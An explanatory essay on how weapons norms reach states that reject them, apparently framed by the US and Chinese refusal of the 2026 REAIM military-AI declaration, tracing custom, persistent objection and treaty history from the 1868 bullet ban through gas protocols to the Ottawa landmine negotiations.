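# Why major military powers refuse non-binding declarations on military AI, and what follows

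## Declarations, treaties and how a norm can reach a state that rejects it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, plan operations and, in some cases, run autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Since 2023, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced declarations on how governments should develop and use such systems. A government that endorses one of these declarations and then ignores it breaks no law. Yet the United States and China both declined to endorse the declaration of February 2026 at the summit in A Coruña, Spain (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). It is not obvious what they gained by refusing a text that could not bind them, or what the other governments lost. The answer depends on how a norm, a shared standard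 of acceptable conduct, affects a state that never agreed to it.

### Declarations, treaties and custom

A hypothetical weapon helps to distinguish the legal terms. Suppose an arms maker develops an artillery shell that permanently deafens everyone within a hundred metres. One large military buys it, and fifty other governments want it eliminated.

The easiest step for governments is to publish a non-binding declaration, a political commitment never to use deafening shells. It takes effect as soon as they endorse it, usually without a vote in any parliament. If one of them later fires such a shell, the others can accuse it of bad faith, but they cannot take it to court for breaking the declaration.

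A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Joining usually takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty to show that it intends to join, and under the general law of treaties it must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then accepts the obligations in full by ratifying, normally after following the procedure its constitution requires. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A state that stays out is a non-party, and the treaty itself does not bind it.

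Years can pass between signing a treaty and ratifying it, for reasons that have little to do with how an army behaves. The American Branch of the International Law Association (2020) described one example, the Geneva Conventions' 1977 protocol on civil wars. Three presidents, including Ronald Reagan, asked the Senate for consent to ratify it, and a later government review concluded that American military practice already conformed to it, but the United States remained a non-party. So a state can stay outside a treaty without rejecting its rules, and may follow those rules for reasons other than the treaty.

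Customary international law binds states generally, without their signature. The standard guide to identifying it is *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law. The guide requires two elements, each established separately. The first is a general practice that is "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent". The second is acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*), meaning that states act as they do because they believe the law requires or permits it. The Commission notes that governments regularly roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, yet nobody thinks this has created a legal duty. If most armies avoided the deafening shell for years and said that the law forbade it, a ban could arise without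 a treaty. The Commission sets no minimum period, though it rules out "instant custom".

Written texts can contribute to this process. A treaty may record a custom that already exists, strengthen one that is emerging, or start a practice that later becomes custom. The Commission warns against assuming the last of these lightly, partly because the treaty itself explains why its parties comply, so their restraint is poor evidence of a wider rule. The conduct of non-parties therefore has "particular value". A court would learn little from fifty parties refraining from using deafening shells, but much more if the one military that owns the shells also stopped using them and gave a legal reason.

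A declaration cannot create customary law by itself, but it may serve as evidence of what states accept as law, or encourage a practice that grows into law. Texts from bodies or conferences with limited membership usually carry less weight than those of the UN General Assembly, which includes nearly every state. The International Law Commission also says that negative votes, abstentions and refusals to join a consensus can be evidence that states do not accept a rule as law. Refusing to endorse a non-binding declaration can therefore have some small legal value.

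### Ways for a powerful state to resist custom

A state that dislikes an emerging custom can try to become a persistent objector. If it objected while the rule was forming and goes on objecting, the rule does not apply to it. The International Law Commission requires the state to object clearly, make its objection known to other states, and repeat it whenever silence would suggest a change of mind. A verbal objection is enough, so the state does not have to use a weapon to object to a ban on it. An objection first made after the rule has formed is too late, and a state that drops its objection is bound from then on. The Commission leaves open how the doctrine relates to peremptory norms, the small class of rules from which no state may depart.

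States find these conditions hard to keep meeting. When a maximum territorial sea of twelve nautical miles was becoming the rule, several states held out for three, four or six miles, but they eventually dropped their objections as part of a wider settlement on the law of the sea. On the Commission's account, a state that does not endorse a declaration and does not explain why has probably not done enough to earn an exemption.

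The more ambitious way to resist a norm is to dispute whose practice counts. In 1969, in a dispute over the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice held that the practice behind a new customary rule must include that of states "whose interests are specially affected". For a rule on navigation, these are clearly coastal states and the states whose flags ships fly, but it is much less clear which states they are for a rule on weapons.

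The United States has taken a view of customary law that favours large militaries. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of the customary law of war. The US government replied in a letter of November 2006, signed by the legal adviser of the State Department and the general counsel of the Defense Department, and later published as an article, *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross* (Bellinger and Haynes, 2007). Bellinger and Haynes agreed that many of the rules in the study do apply, and objected mainly to its method. They argued that the study relied too much on military manuals and too little on what armies do in operations. They also objected that it gave weight to General Assembly resolutions, which a government may support for reasons unrelated to law, and too little weight to contrary practice by states that had not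 joined the relevant treaties. The study treated any state that took part in an armed conflict as specially affected where its practice was relevant to that conflict, but Bellinger and Haynes wanted to reserve the label for states with a "distinctive history of participation" in war.

Bellinger and Haynes applied this reading to environmental damage. The study had found a customary ban on methods of warfare expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. It added that the United States appeared to be a persistent objector to the ban, and that the United States, Britain and France were persistent objectors to its application to nuclear weapons. Bellinger and Haynes rejected this exemption and argued that no such customary rule had formed at all, because specially affected states had objected from the start. A persistent objector is exempt from a rule that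 still binds other states, but on the American argument, the objections of a few military powers can prevent the rule from forming for any state.

The International Law Commission accepts part of this, saying that an objection by a significant number of states can stop a rule from forming and that the participation of specially affected states is an indispensable factor. But it adds that the term "specially affected" "should not be taken to refer to the relative power of States". In the Commission's 2018 debate on the text, one member pointed out that small states can qualify, as landlocked states do on access to the sea. Heller (2018), in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, observed that the United States had used the doctrine to claim a privileged role for itself and other powerful states, although neither the Court nor legal scholars had worked it out systematically.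 Heller concluded that a coherent version would give the states of the Global South considerable power over custom. Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, also wants to use the doctrine against the dominance of powerful states.

The narrower American reading looks weak on its own terms. A state whose villagers were deafened by a shell has at least as strong a claim to be specially affected as the state whose army fired it. But no court has automatic authority to settle such a question for every state, so a rule can be accepted as custom elsewhere for a long time without the United States accepting it. In comments to the Commission on protecting the environment in war, the United States (2022) was still raising concerns about the Red Cross study's methodology.

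### Why the forum matters

Where governments negotiate a text largely determines who can stop it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties, works by consensus, so a single party can block any decision by formally objecting. A party that owns a weapon can therefore veto a ban on it, and can do so quietly by asking for more study or softer wording year after year. The advantage of consensus is that the militaries that matter most have at least acquiesced in any text that is adopted.

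No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of every great power. It did so in 2025 with a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. All the nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. Such a resolution records where most governments stand, but it does not oblige the outvoted states to do anything. By the Commission's reasoning, the recorded votes and abstentions also help those states show that they never accepted the rule as law.

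The remaining option is a conference of the willing. A few governments announce a process, invite anyone who shares the aim, and finish the text with whoever stays. Canada did this for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions, after talks in the CCW had failed to produce a ban. Unwilling states cannot hold up the others, so the text can be stricter than anything a consensus body would pass. The drawback is that the states with the most weapons may be missing. REAIM is a similar conference, though it produces declarations rather than treaties. RSIS calls it an initiative of two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, and notes that they also sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI.

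### Five channels to an outsider

If fifty states now conclude a treaty banning deafening shells and the great power that owns them refuses to join, the ban can still reach that power in five ways.

One way a norm can reach a state that rejects it is through reputation. A state that fires the shell is now doing something fifty governments have called unacceptable, and the news will show the pictures with that description. Bower (2017), in *Norms without the great powers*, treats a law-abiding image as a source of status in world politics, and argues in an article of the same title that treaties put social pressure on non-parties as well as members. A government that needs allies, UN votes or foreign bases has more to lose than one that has stopped caring what its critics think.

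The great power faces a more practical problem if it fights alongside states that have joined the ban, because those allies may be unable to carry the shells, store them on their territory or call in a strike that uses them. To preserve interoperability, the ability of allied forces to operate together, the great power may have to leave the shells at home. But it can also persuade the treaty's drafters to allow for joint operations.

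A treaty can affect a state that rejects it through the companies that supply and finance its weapons. A company that makes the fuse for a shell in a country that has joined the treaty may have to stop. Banks and pension funds may decline to hold shares in the firm that assembles the shell, and a manufacturer with profitable civilian business may decide that the contract is not worth the trouble. A great power can usually build its own factory, so this pressure tends to raise the cost of a weapon without eliminating it. The effect is probably greater on states that import their arms.

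The fourth channel is domestic law and politics. Legislators can forbid exports or cut funding, campaigners can make the shell an election issue, and military lawyers can write a limit into the army's own rules. The state can accept all of these without conceding that international law binds it. Bellinger and Haynes give the example of the United States, which applies the rules in its military manuals in civil wars as well as in wars between states, but says that in civil wars it does so as policy and not because the law obliges it. A soldier under orders may not notice the difference, but a later government can change a policy without breaking a legal obligation.

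Custom is the only one of the five that can make the ban's terms legally binding on a state that never joined. But it is slow, for the reasons above, and a determined great power can contest it.

A non-binding declaration is weaker through several of these channels. Unless governments write its promises into their own laws or contracts, it gives an ally's soldiers no legal ground to refuse a joint operation and does not close any factories. Its remaining influence comes mostly through reputation, domestic politics and modest evidence towards a future customary rule.

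### Telling restraint from coincidence

A state that does not use a banned weapon may have reasons other than the ban. The Red Cross study cited, as part of its evidence for a rule against exploding bullets, a report that Jordan does not use, make or stockpile them. Bellinger and Haynes replied that the report did not give Jordan's reasons. Jordan might have felt a legal duty, or it might have had no use for the bullets. The Permanent Court of International Justice made the same point in the *Lotus* case of 1927, in a passage the International Law Commission quotes. The court said that states had often abstained from bringing a certain kind of prosecution, but that this did not show they felt obliged to abstain.

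Three tests help to separate a norm that constrains from one that merely coincides with what a state wanted anyway.

1. Did conduct change after the norm appeared? If the army had already scrapped its deafening shells, or never bought any, the ban explains nothing. A change at the right time is better evidence, though a cheaper or more accurate weapon may have arrived in the same year.

2. Did the state forgo the weapon when it would have been useful? This calls for a situation in which commanders had the shell, faced a target that suited it and had no equally good substitute. The Commission applies similar reasoning to custom, where practice that goes against a state's clear interests, or costs it a good deal, is more likely to reflect acceptance as law.

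3. Do decision-makers' own records cite the norm? Minutes, orders and internal legal advice are worth more here than speeches, since a government may credit its principles for a choice it made on cost. The trouble is that such records often stay secret for decades, and for recent weapons there may be nothing to read.

The tests do not require a legal motive. A president who withdraws the shell because its use would embarrass an ally has yielded to the norm, even if no lawyer would count the decision towards customary law. A violation does not prove that the norm has failed, either. The Commission cites the International Court of Justice's view that a state which breaks a recognised rule, but defends itself by appealing to an exception within the rule, confirms it. If the great power fires the shell and falsely insists that it was an ordinary one, the lie is some evidence that the ban has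 reached it. Open use, without excuse or concealment, would be a much worse sign for the fifty.

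## 1868 to 1977: bullets, gas and the states that joined late or never

Governments have been agreeing to ban particular weapons since 1868, and in most cases at least one large military stayed out or joined decades late. The agreements of 1868, 1899 and 1907 are called "declarations", but they were treaties.

### Exploding and expanding bullets

In 1863 the Russian military invented a bullet that exploded on contact with a hard surface, mainly for blowing up ammunition wagons. Four years later it had a version that exploded on contact with soft targets, including people. This second bullet led to the 1868 ban, according to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a page on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. Russia did not want to use the new bullet or let its rivals have it, so it invited them to St Petersburg to give it up together.

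Britain, France, Prussia, Austria-Hungary and most other European states agreed, and they gave up very little. The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, as published by the ICRC, committed the parties to renounce explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, which included rifle bullets but excluded most artillery shells. The promise applied only in a war between parties and lapsed as soon as a non-party joined either side, so no army had to forgo a bullet that its enemy could lawfully fire. The preamble stated a broader principle, that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces and that weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" go beyond it.

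An ordinary rifle bullet already puts most soldiers out of action, so infantry had little use for exploding ones. But in the First World War, British pilots fired explosive and incendiary bullets at German airships to ignite the hydrogen inside, and the jurists who drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1923 proposed to permit such bullets. The ban gave way where exploding bullets were useful, so its survival in infantry combat is poor evidence that the norm constrained anyone.

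The peace conference that met at The Hague in 1899 took up expanding bullets, which Britain was already using. The hard metal jacket of such a bullet leaves part of the soft lead core exposed, so the bullet flattens in the body and makes a wider wound. The best-known type, the dum-dum, came from an arsenal near Calcutta. Tsar Nicholas II had called the conference partly to slow an arms race that Russia could hardly afford. Germany and Austria-Hungary had new quick-firing artillery, and *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) describes how the Russian war minister first thought of a private deal with Austria-Hungary to put off matching it. Expanding bullets were not on the Tsar's programme, but the Swiss and Dutch delegations raised them after a public outcry over Britain's use of them in Sudan in 1898.

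Holls (1900) reproduces the debate at length in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, though he was secretary of the American delegation and plainly took its side. The British delegate, General Sir John Ardagh, argued that the army's new eight-millimetre bullet was too narrow to stop a charging man. He described a man in one of Britain's Indian wars who was hit by five of these bullets and then walked a considerable distance to a British hospital to have his wounds dressed. He said the dum-dum merely restored some of the shock of older, wider bullets, to which nobody had objected. He blamed its reputation on experiments at Tübingen, in which a German surgeon had fired a different bullet with much more lead exposed. Ardagh also defended the bullet's use against "savage races". Chas reports that this caused general consternation, and that a Russian delegate called it contrary to the humanitarian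 spirit of the age.

The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, said that the United States was satisfied with its own fully jacketed bullet and had no intention of using the prohibited kind. But he objected that the text banned a form of construction, so a designer could obey it and still produce a crueller bullet, such as one that turned end over end inside the body. He wanted to ban any bullet that did more harm than was necessary to put a man out of action. He also objected that the conference was condemning the dum-dum without evidence.

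He was right about the designers. Chas recounts that by 1914 a British surgeon was pointing out that Germany's new pointed bullet tended to tumble inside the body and cause grievous wounds. Britain had by then adopted a tumbling bullet of its own. But Crozier's wording would have left each army to judge whether its own bullets were cruel, and Ardagh had already shown that an army would defend its own. The committee kept the original text by twenty votes to two, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining.

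Before the final session, the Dutch delegate Jonkheer van Karnebeek tried to persuade the British by pointing out that the ban would apply only between parties, so Britain could go on using the bullets in its colonial wars. Lord Pauncefote, for Britain, replied that his instructions did not let him accept a text that condemned bullets British experts considered humane enough. The ban would have barely affected the wars Britain was then fighting. Britain wanted freedom to design future bullets, but it also objected to the condemnation itself. The vote was easy for most other governments, since few armies besides Britain's used the bullets in combat.

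Britain went to war with the Boer republics a few months later. Neither side had joined the declaration, yet the British army returned to its fully jacketed bullet, and the newspapers that had defended the dum-dum mostly stopped. By 1907 Britain had abandoned all plans to use expanding bullets in combat. Its military delegates still advised joining only if the ban was universal, because they feared facing an enemy with better bullets. The UK Government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907) records that Britain joined on 30 August 1907, a day after Portugal. Every government at the 1899 conference except the United States had now accepted the ban.

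This is fairly good evidence that a norm can influence a state that voted against it. Britain changed its conduct within months, even though its officers believed the bullet saved their soldiers' lives. But the evidence has gaps. The Boers were white opponents, whom the British public saw as covered by the laws of war, and historians cited by Chas write that Britain managed publicity about its continued use of expanding ammunition in the empire. The delegates' advice also concerned military advantage rather than cruelty.

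The American case is much weaker evidence of constraint, because the United States had already settled on another bullet. It has also kept Crozier's position for more than a century. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which cites him in a footnote, holds that expanding bullets are unlawful only if they are calculated to cause superfluous injury. In 2013 the Defense and State Departments reviewed the question and again concluded that the 1899 ban is not customary law. The manual attributes the rarity of such bullets in war partly to technical problems, which implies that other states' restraint was partly a coincidence. *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* (Coupland and Loye, 2003) treats the ban as customary law, as do the British military manual and the Red Cross study of custom. The statute of the International Criminal Court lists the use of expanding bullets as a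 war crime, but the United States interprets that provision as covering only bullets calculated to cause superfluous injury.

### Weapons that barely existed

The same conference banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Only the United States voted against. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, the best-known naval strategist of the day, gave three reasons, which Holls reproduces. First, nobody had yet produced a practical gas shell, so delegates could not know whether it would decide battles or cause needless injury. Second, people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, yet every navy and army now used them. Third, it was illogical to be "tender about asphyxiating men with gas" when everyone accepted sinking a warship at midnight and drowning four or five hundred sailors.

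Mahan argued that a state should not bind itself on a weapon whose effects it cannot yet judge. The worry is reasonable, but it rules out a ban as premature at the best time to adopt one, before anyone has built factories or trained troops around the weapon. Eight years later, the same reasoning had led to complacency. In a confidential memorandum for the American delegates to the second Hague conference, Brigadier General Davis repeated Mahan's reasons and added that, as far as he could learn, no government was even investigating such shells (*Working Memoranda*, 1907). He advised supporting repeal if anyone proposed a revision, but did not think the matter important enough to raise.

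On 22 April 1915 German troops at Ypres opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the Allied trenches. Germany had joined the gas declaration in 1900, but its defenders pointed out that a cylinder is not a projectile. In the House of Commons that May, according to Hansard (1915), a British minister conceded that the text covered only projectiles but added that its purpose was obviously to stop the gas. Britain released chlorine at Loos in September, and both sides later fired gas shells, which the text plainly covered. The main belligerents of 1915 were all parties to the declaration, so American absence cannot explain its failure. Crozier's warning about technical wording concerned bullets, but it also fits what happened with gas fairly well.

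Mahan's suggestion that gas might turn out to be merciful also resurfaced later. The Trench, a website on chemical disarmament, describes how advocates of chemical warfare called gas humane because at most 6,062 of the 180,983 British soldiers officially listed as gassed had died. The death count leaves out the men who lived on with damaged lungs and eyes.

The positions reversed on bombing from the air. The 1899 conference first considered a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but Crozier persuaded it to settle for five years. He argued that balloons were too inaccurate to use without hitting people unconnected with the fighting, but that invention might change this. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that Germany, France, Italy and Japan joined the ban, which expired in September 1905. Aircraft had improved by the second conference in 1907, and this made the leading powers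 more reserved, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. The United States and Britain ratified a renewed ban, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not join.

The United States lost nothing by joining. Davis had told its delegates that he knew of no modern government that had seriously proposed to bomb from balloons. Germany, which had Zeppelins, and France, which had an early lead in aeroplanes, were among the states that declined. Italy dropped bombs in Libya in 1911 during a war with the Ottoman Empire, which had signed the ban but never ratified it. German airships bombed English towns from January 1915. The declaration applied only to wars between parties, so it governed neither world war. The two leading powers that had joined it, the United States and Britain, built the largest heavy-bomber fleets of the Second World War. The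 declaration formally remains in force because it was to last until the close of a third peace conference, which never met, but it has had no visible effect on American or British conduct.

### The Geneva Protocol and the gas that armies held back

After 1918 the United States reversed its position on gas. At a conference on the arms trade in Geneva in 1925, its delegation proposed a ban on exporting poison gas, and the negotiators turned this into a ban on using it. The resulting Geneva Protocol prohibits using poisonous gases, "analogous" materials and bacteriological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Many states also reserved the right to reply in kind, so in practice they promised only not to use gas first.

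The United States signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, but the Senate did not consent to ratification at the time. The army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the chemical industry campaigned against the protocol, and in December 1926 its supporters sent it back to committee rather than lose a vote. Japan also signed in 1925, but it did not ratify until 1970, and the United States did not until 1975. Two of the largest militaries in the Second World War were therefore not parties to the protocol during the war.

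Japan used gas repeatedly in China from 1937. Italy, which had joined the protocol, sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936. The victims could not retaliate in kind, and both countries held back against enemies who could. Germany murdered people in gas chambers on an enormous scale but did not use its new nerve agents on the battlefield, partly because its chemists suspected that the Allies had them too. This suggests that countries held back largely because they feared retaliation, and that treaty membership had very little effect.

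Gas was also hard to use. It depended on the wind, slowed the attacker's own troops and did little against soldiers with good masks. When Winston Churchill asked in 1944 for a cold-blooded study of using gas against Germany, his military planners advised against it on practical grounds. Churchill was unconvinced, but complained that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". It is hard to say whether moral opposition or military advice stopped him. Britain had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1930, but in 1940 it had still planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches.

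The strongest evidence for the norm comes from the Pacific war in 1945. Nearly 7,000 Americans died taking Iwo Jima, where the defenders fought from caves and tunnels that were well suited to gas attack. Japan could no longer do much to retaliate against American cities, and the United States had large stocks of gas and no treaty obligation to Japan not to use it. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, raised the possibility of using gas against such positions that spring. But President Roosevelt had promised in June 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, saying that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed it. No American commander used it in battle before the war ended.

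Practical obstacles still mattered, since there was not enough gas in place in the Pacific for a campaign, and Japan could have retaliated against the Chinese. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro explains much of the wartime restraint by the habits of armies, which had never worked gas into their preferred way of fighting. This competes only partly with the norm against gas as an explanation, because the norm also shaped those habits. Officers who expect political leaders to forbid a weapon have little reason to plan around it. Fear of retaliation probably explains most of the restraint in Europe. It explains much less of the restraint at Iwo Jima, where the United States, a non-party, had a usable weapon, a suitable target and a president who had publicly opposed gas, partly because of its bad reputation.

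The Vietnam War tested how far the norm extended. American forces sprayed herbicides over forests and crops and used tear gas to drive fighters out of tunnels. The United States was still not a party to the protocol and could have replied that it was not bound. Instead it argued that the protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, and in 1966 it supported a General Assembly resolution calling on all states to observe the protocol's principles. In December 1969 the Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that the prohibition covered chemicals toxic to people, animals or plants. Only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against, although Britain soon announced that it too considered the tear gas CS to be outside the protocol.

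The dispute delayed American ratification of the protocol until President Ford found a compromise in 1974. He kept the American reading of the law but renounced, as a matter of policy, the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. He also renounced the first use of tear gas in war, except in defensive operations to save lives. The Senate then consented without opposition, and Ford put the policy into an executive order in April 1975. The official record links this change in American conduct to the protocol, but the large spraying programme had already ended in 1971, so the army no longer needed the herbicides when Ford made the commitment.

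### Additional Protocol I

The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, concluded in 1977, sets out how armed forces must choose targets, protect civilians and treat prisoners in wars between states. It bans no specific weapon, but it obliges its parties to check whether any new weapon would be unlawful. China and Russia have both joined. The United States signed it in 1977, but in 1987 President Reagan told the Senate that he would not seek ratification, calling the protocol "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". He objected that it treated some wars of national liberation as wars between states, and that it could give combatant status to fighters who did not distinguish themselves from civilians. India, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined either.

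Reagan added that he would work with allies to have the treaty's good provisions recognised as customary law. That same month a State Department lawyer, Michael Matheson, listed the principles in the protocol that the United States supported, including the protection of civilians from deliberate attack. American lawyers have since accepted some provisions, such as the rule against attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and rejected others, such as the environmental provisions that Bellinger and Haynes disputed.

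The protocol probably isn't responsible for most of the resulting restraint. The Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974, three years before the protocol required them of its parties. American military manuals also recognised several of the protocol's basic protections for civilians before 1977. The United States follows the protocol on these points, despite rejecting it as a whole, because they match what it already claimed to do.

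Article 75, which guarantees humane treatment and a fair trial to people in an enemy's hands, is a better test. After September 2001 the United States held prisoners without these guarantees and tortured some of them during interrogation. Its officials thought this useful at the time. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), four Supreme Court justices cited Article 75 in an opinion against the military commissions set up to try the prisoners. In 2011 the Obama administration announced that the United States would apply the article's principles "out of a sense of legal obligation", the language of customary law. The commitment covers detainees in wars between states, and the United States did not classify its conflict with al-Qaeda as such a war.

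## 1996 to 2021: the landmine ban and the powers outside it

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, trips its wire or comes too close. Most types stay live long after the army that laid them has gone, and they kill farmers and children as well as soldiers. In the mid-1990s they killed or maimed more than 25,000 people a year, according to President Clinton (White House, *Remarks by the President on Land Mines*, 1997). But they were also cheap, and a small force could use them to guard a position or slow a much larger attacker. Unlike gas shells, which barely existed when governments banned them in 1899, mines were already in the depots of armies all over the world, so a ban would require many governments to give up a weapon they used.

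### How the objectors lost their veto

Governments first tried to restrict mines through the CCW. A conference to strengthen its protocol on mines ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 without a ban, although more than 40 states already wanted one. The amended protocol lets armies keep laying anti-personnel mines, provided the mines can be detected and removed. According to *The U.S. Landmine Policy Complies with International Law*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the protocol also requires mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves, and allows longer-lasting ones only in marked, fenced and monitored areas.

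Canada then invited the states that wanted a ban to meet in Ottawa that October. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) lists 50 full participants, including the United States, and 24 observers, including Russia, India and Pakistan. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. This surprised the delegates, since only about 50 governments had publicly supported a total ban.

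In December the UN General Assembly urged states to negotiate a ban as soon as possible. *Adoption of the Convention*, a history on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website, gives the vote as 155 to none, with ten abstentions. The United States had sponsored the resolution, but in January 1997 it decided to seek a ban only in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that, like the CCW, works by consensus. Leklem reported that August, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, that it chose the Conference because Russia and China, two of the largest producers of mines, were members. But the Conference could not agree even to start negotiations.

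The Canadian-led talks, known as the Ottawa process, worked from an Austrian draft of a total ban. In June 1997 the organisers asked governments meeting in Brussels to endorse a non-binding declaration setting out the essentials of such a ban, and 97 of the 156 states present did so. Only those states could take part fully in the final negotiation, which opened in Oslo on 1 September. Others could observe but had no vote. If the participants could not agree on a point, a two-thirds majority would decide it.

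A state that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban by itself in the CCW, but under the Oslo rules it needed two thirds of the participants to agree to write an exception into the text. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, counted 90 full participants, about a third of them African. Mozambique and Angola were among the most heavily mined countries in the world, and the African states could defeat any concession by staying united, which they did. The chairman, the South African diplomat Jakob Selebi, never called a vote. He and his deputies judged what the majority wanted and moved on.

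*The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that this way of making law shifted authority from elected governments to unaccountable campaign groups, and asked responsible states to disarm in the hope that irresponsible ones would follow. Campaigners did have unusual access, and at least four national delegations in Oslo included one. But governments wrote the text, and no state had to join the treaty. The objection to disarming first is stronger, because the treaty gave its parties no assurance about what Russia or China would do.

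### What the United States asked for at Oslo

The United States announced on 18 August that it would take part in the Oslo talks after all, and that it wanted changes to the draft. Some were minor or had fair support, such as stronger provisions for checking compliance. It would not sign without some combination of four others.

The United States wanted an exception for Korea. Clinton said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million, only 27 miles from Seoul. Mines would slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived, and they lay in a marked strip where no civilians lived. Military leaders expected significantly higher casualties and a longer war without the mines, according to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. The American proposal covered activities in support of a United Nations command where such a command had concluded a military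 armistice. In practice this meant only Korea, though the proposal did not name it.

Delegates discussed the exception at length and rejected it. Supporters of the ban feared that other governments would ask for their own exceptions, and Venezuela did want to keep the right to use mines when its security was seriously threatened. Velin reports another argument, made outside the formal sessions, that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, so weakening the text would gain one great power at most. Heavily mined countries had little reason to accept a weaker ban in return.

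The United States also wanted to keep its mixed anti-tank systems, which scatter anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines that stop enemy soldiers from clearing a path by hand. The draft treaty allowed anti-tank mines with "anti-handling devices", which set off the mine if someone tampers with it. American negotiators proposed to count an anti-personnel mine as an anti-handling device if it lay "near" an anti-tank mine. One negotiator compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow", and nobody could define "near".

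Clinton complained that the treaty permitted other countries' anti-tank systems but banned America's. He had a point, since other countries' anti-handling devices and the American anti-personnel mines both protect an anti-tank mine from soldiers on foot, and a sensitive enough anti-handling device can also kill a passer-by. He added that in thousands of tests, only one American mine had failed to destroy itself on time, and it was an hour late. But a civilian could set off the American anti-personnel mines without touching the anti-tank mine. If the conference had accepted the American definition, any army could have made its anti-personnel mines lawful by scattering a few anti-tank mines among them.

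The American demand that came closest to success was for delay. The United States asked that the treaty enter into force only after most producers and users had ratified it, or that states be allowed to defer parts of it for nine years. The first condition would have let states that rejected the ban hold it up for everyone, and the conference settled on forty ratifications by any states. Deferral had more support, including from Japan. Late in the talks, the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to discuss dropping every American demand except a long deferral, which infuriated the campaigners and the strictest governments. The conference considered a transition period open to all states, but the idea lapsed because the Americans did not think the version on offer would let them join early.

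The last American demand was a right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked. Austria's first draft would have let a state leave on 90 days' notice when extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. Several governments objected that states would use such a clause in wartime, when the ban mattered most. The final text requires six months' notice, and if the state is at war when that period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war. A state under attack therefore can't get the release the United States wanted. The clause attracted little attention until five European states gave notice in 2025.

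On 16 September the American delegation asked for 24 more hours to find support. According to RFE/RL (1997), by then it wanted to keep mines in Korea for nine more years and to exempt certain types. The delegation failed to win support, and Clinton announced the next day that he would not sign, saying he could not risk the safety of American troops. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* reported that 89 countries adopted the text anyway. In December 121 governments signed it in Ottawa, and the Mine Ban Treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. Even a longer deferral might not have brought the United States in, since the Senate would still have had to consent.

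### Why Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out

Russia attended Oslo as an observer and said in its closing statement that the treaty ignored the legitimate interests of states that had not taken part fully, contradicted the amended CCW protocol and hindered a global ban. Varda and Popadić (2025), in *Do Wishes Matter?*, explain Russia's position in military terms. Its conventional forces were much weaker against NATO than the Soviet Union's had been, and mines suited its plan to wear down an attacker in stages. It also used them to close its borders to armed groups and to fight separatists in Chechnya. Another, practical obstacle was that Russia would have had to destroy tens of millions of mines within four years.

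China stayed away from the negotiations. It has long land borders and had used mines in its 1979 war with Vietnam. Its foreign ministry said in 2004 that it needed to be able to use mines in self-defence until it found an alternative. Varda and Popadić think this need was weaker than Russia's, because China's main rival lies across an ocean, and expect it to shrink as China's other forces grow.

India and Pakistan were mainly worried about each other. India said it supported eliminating mines eventually but first needed a cheap and effective substitute to defend its long borders. Pakistan, which has the smaller army and a border with no natural barrier in many places, argued that it could not give up mines while India kept them. Both preferred the CCW, where neither could be outvoted, and both joined its amended mines protocol in 1999.

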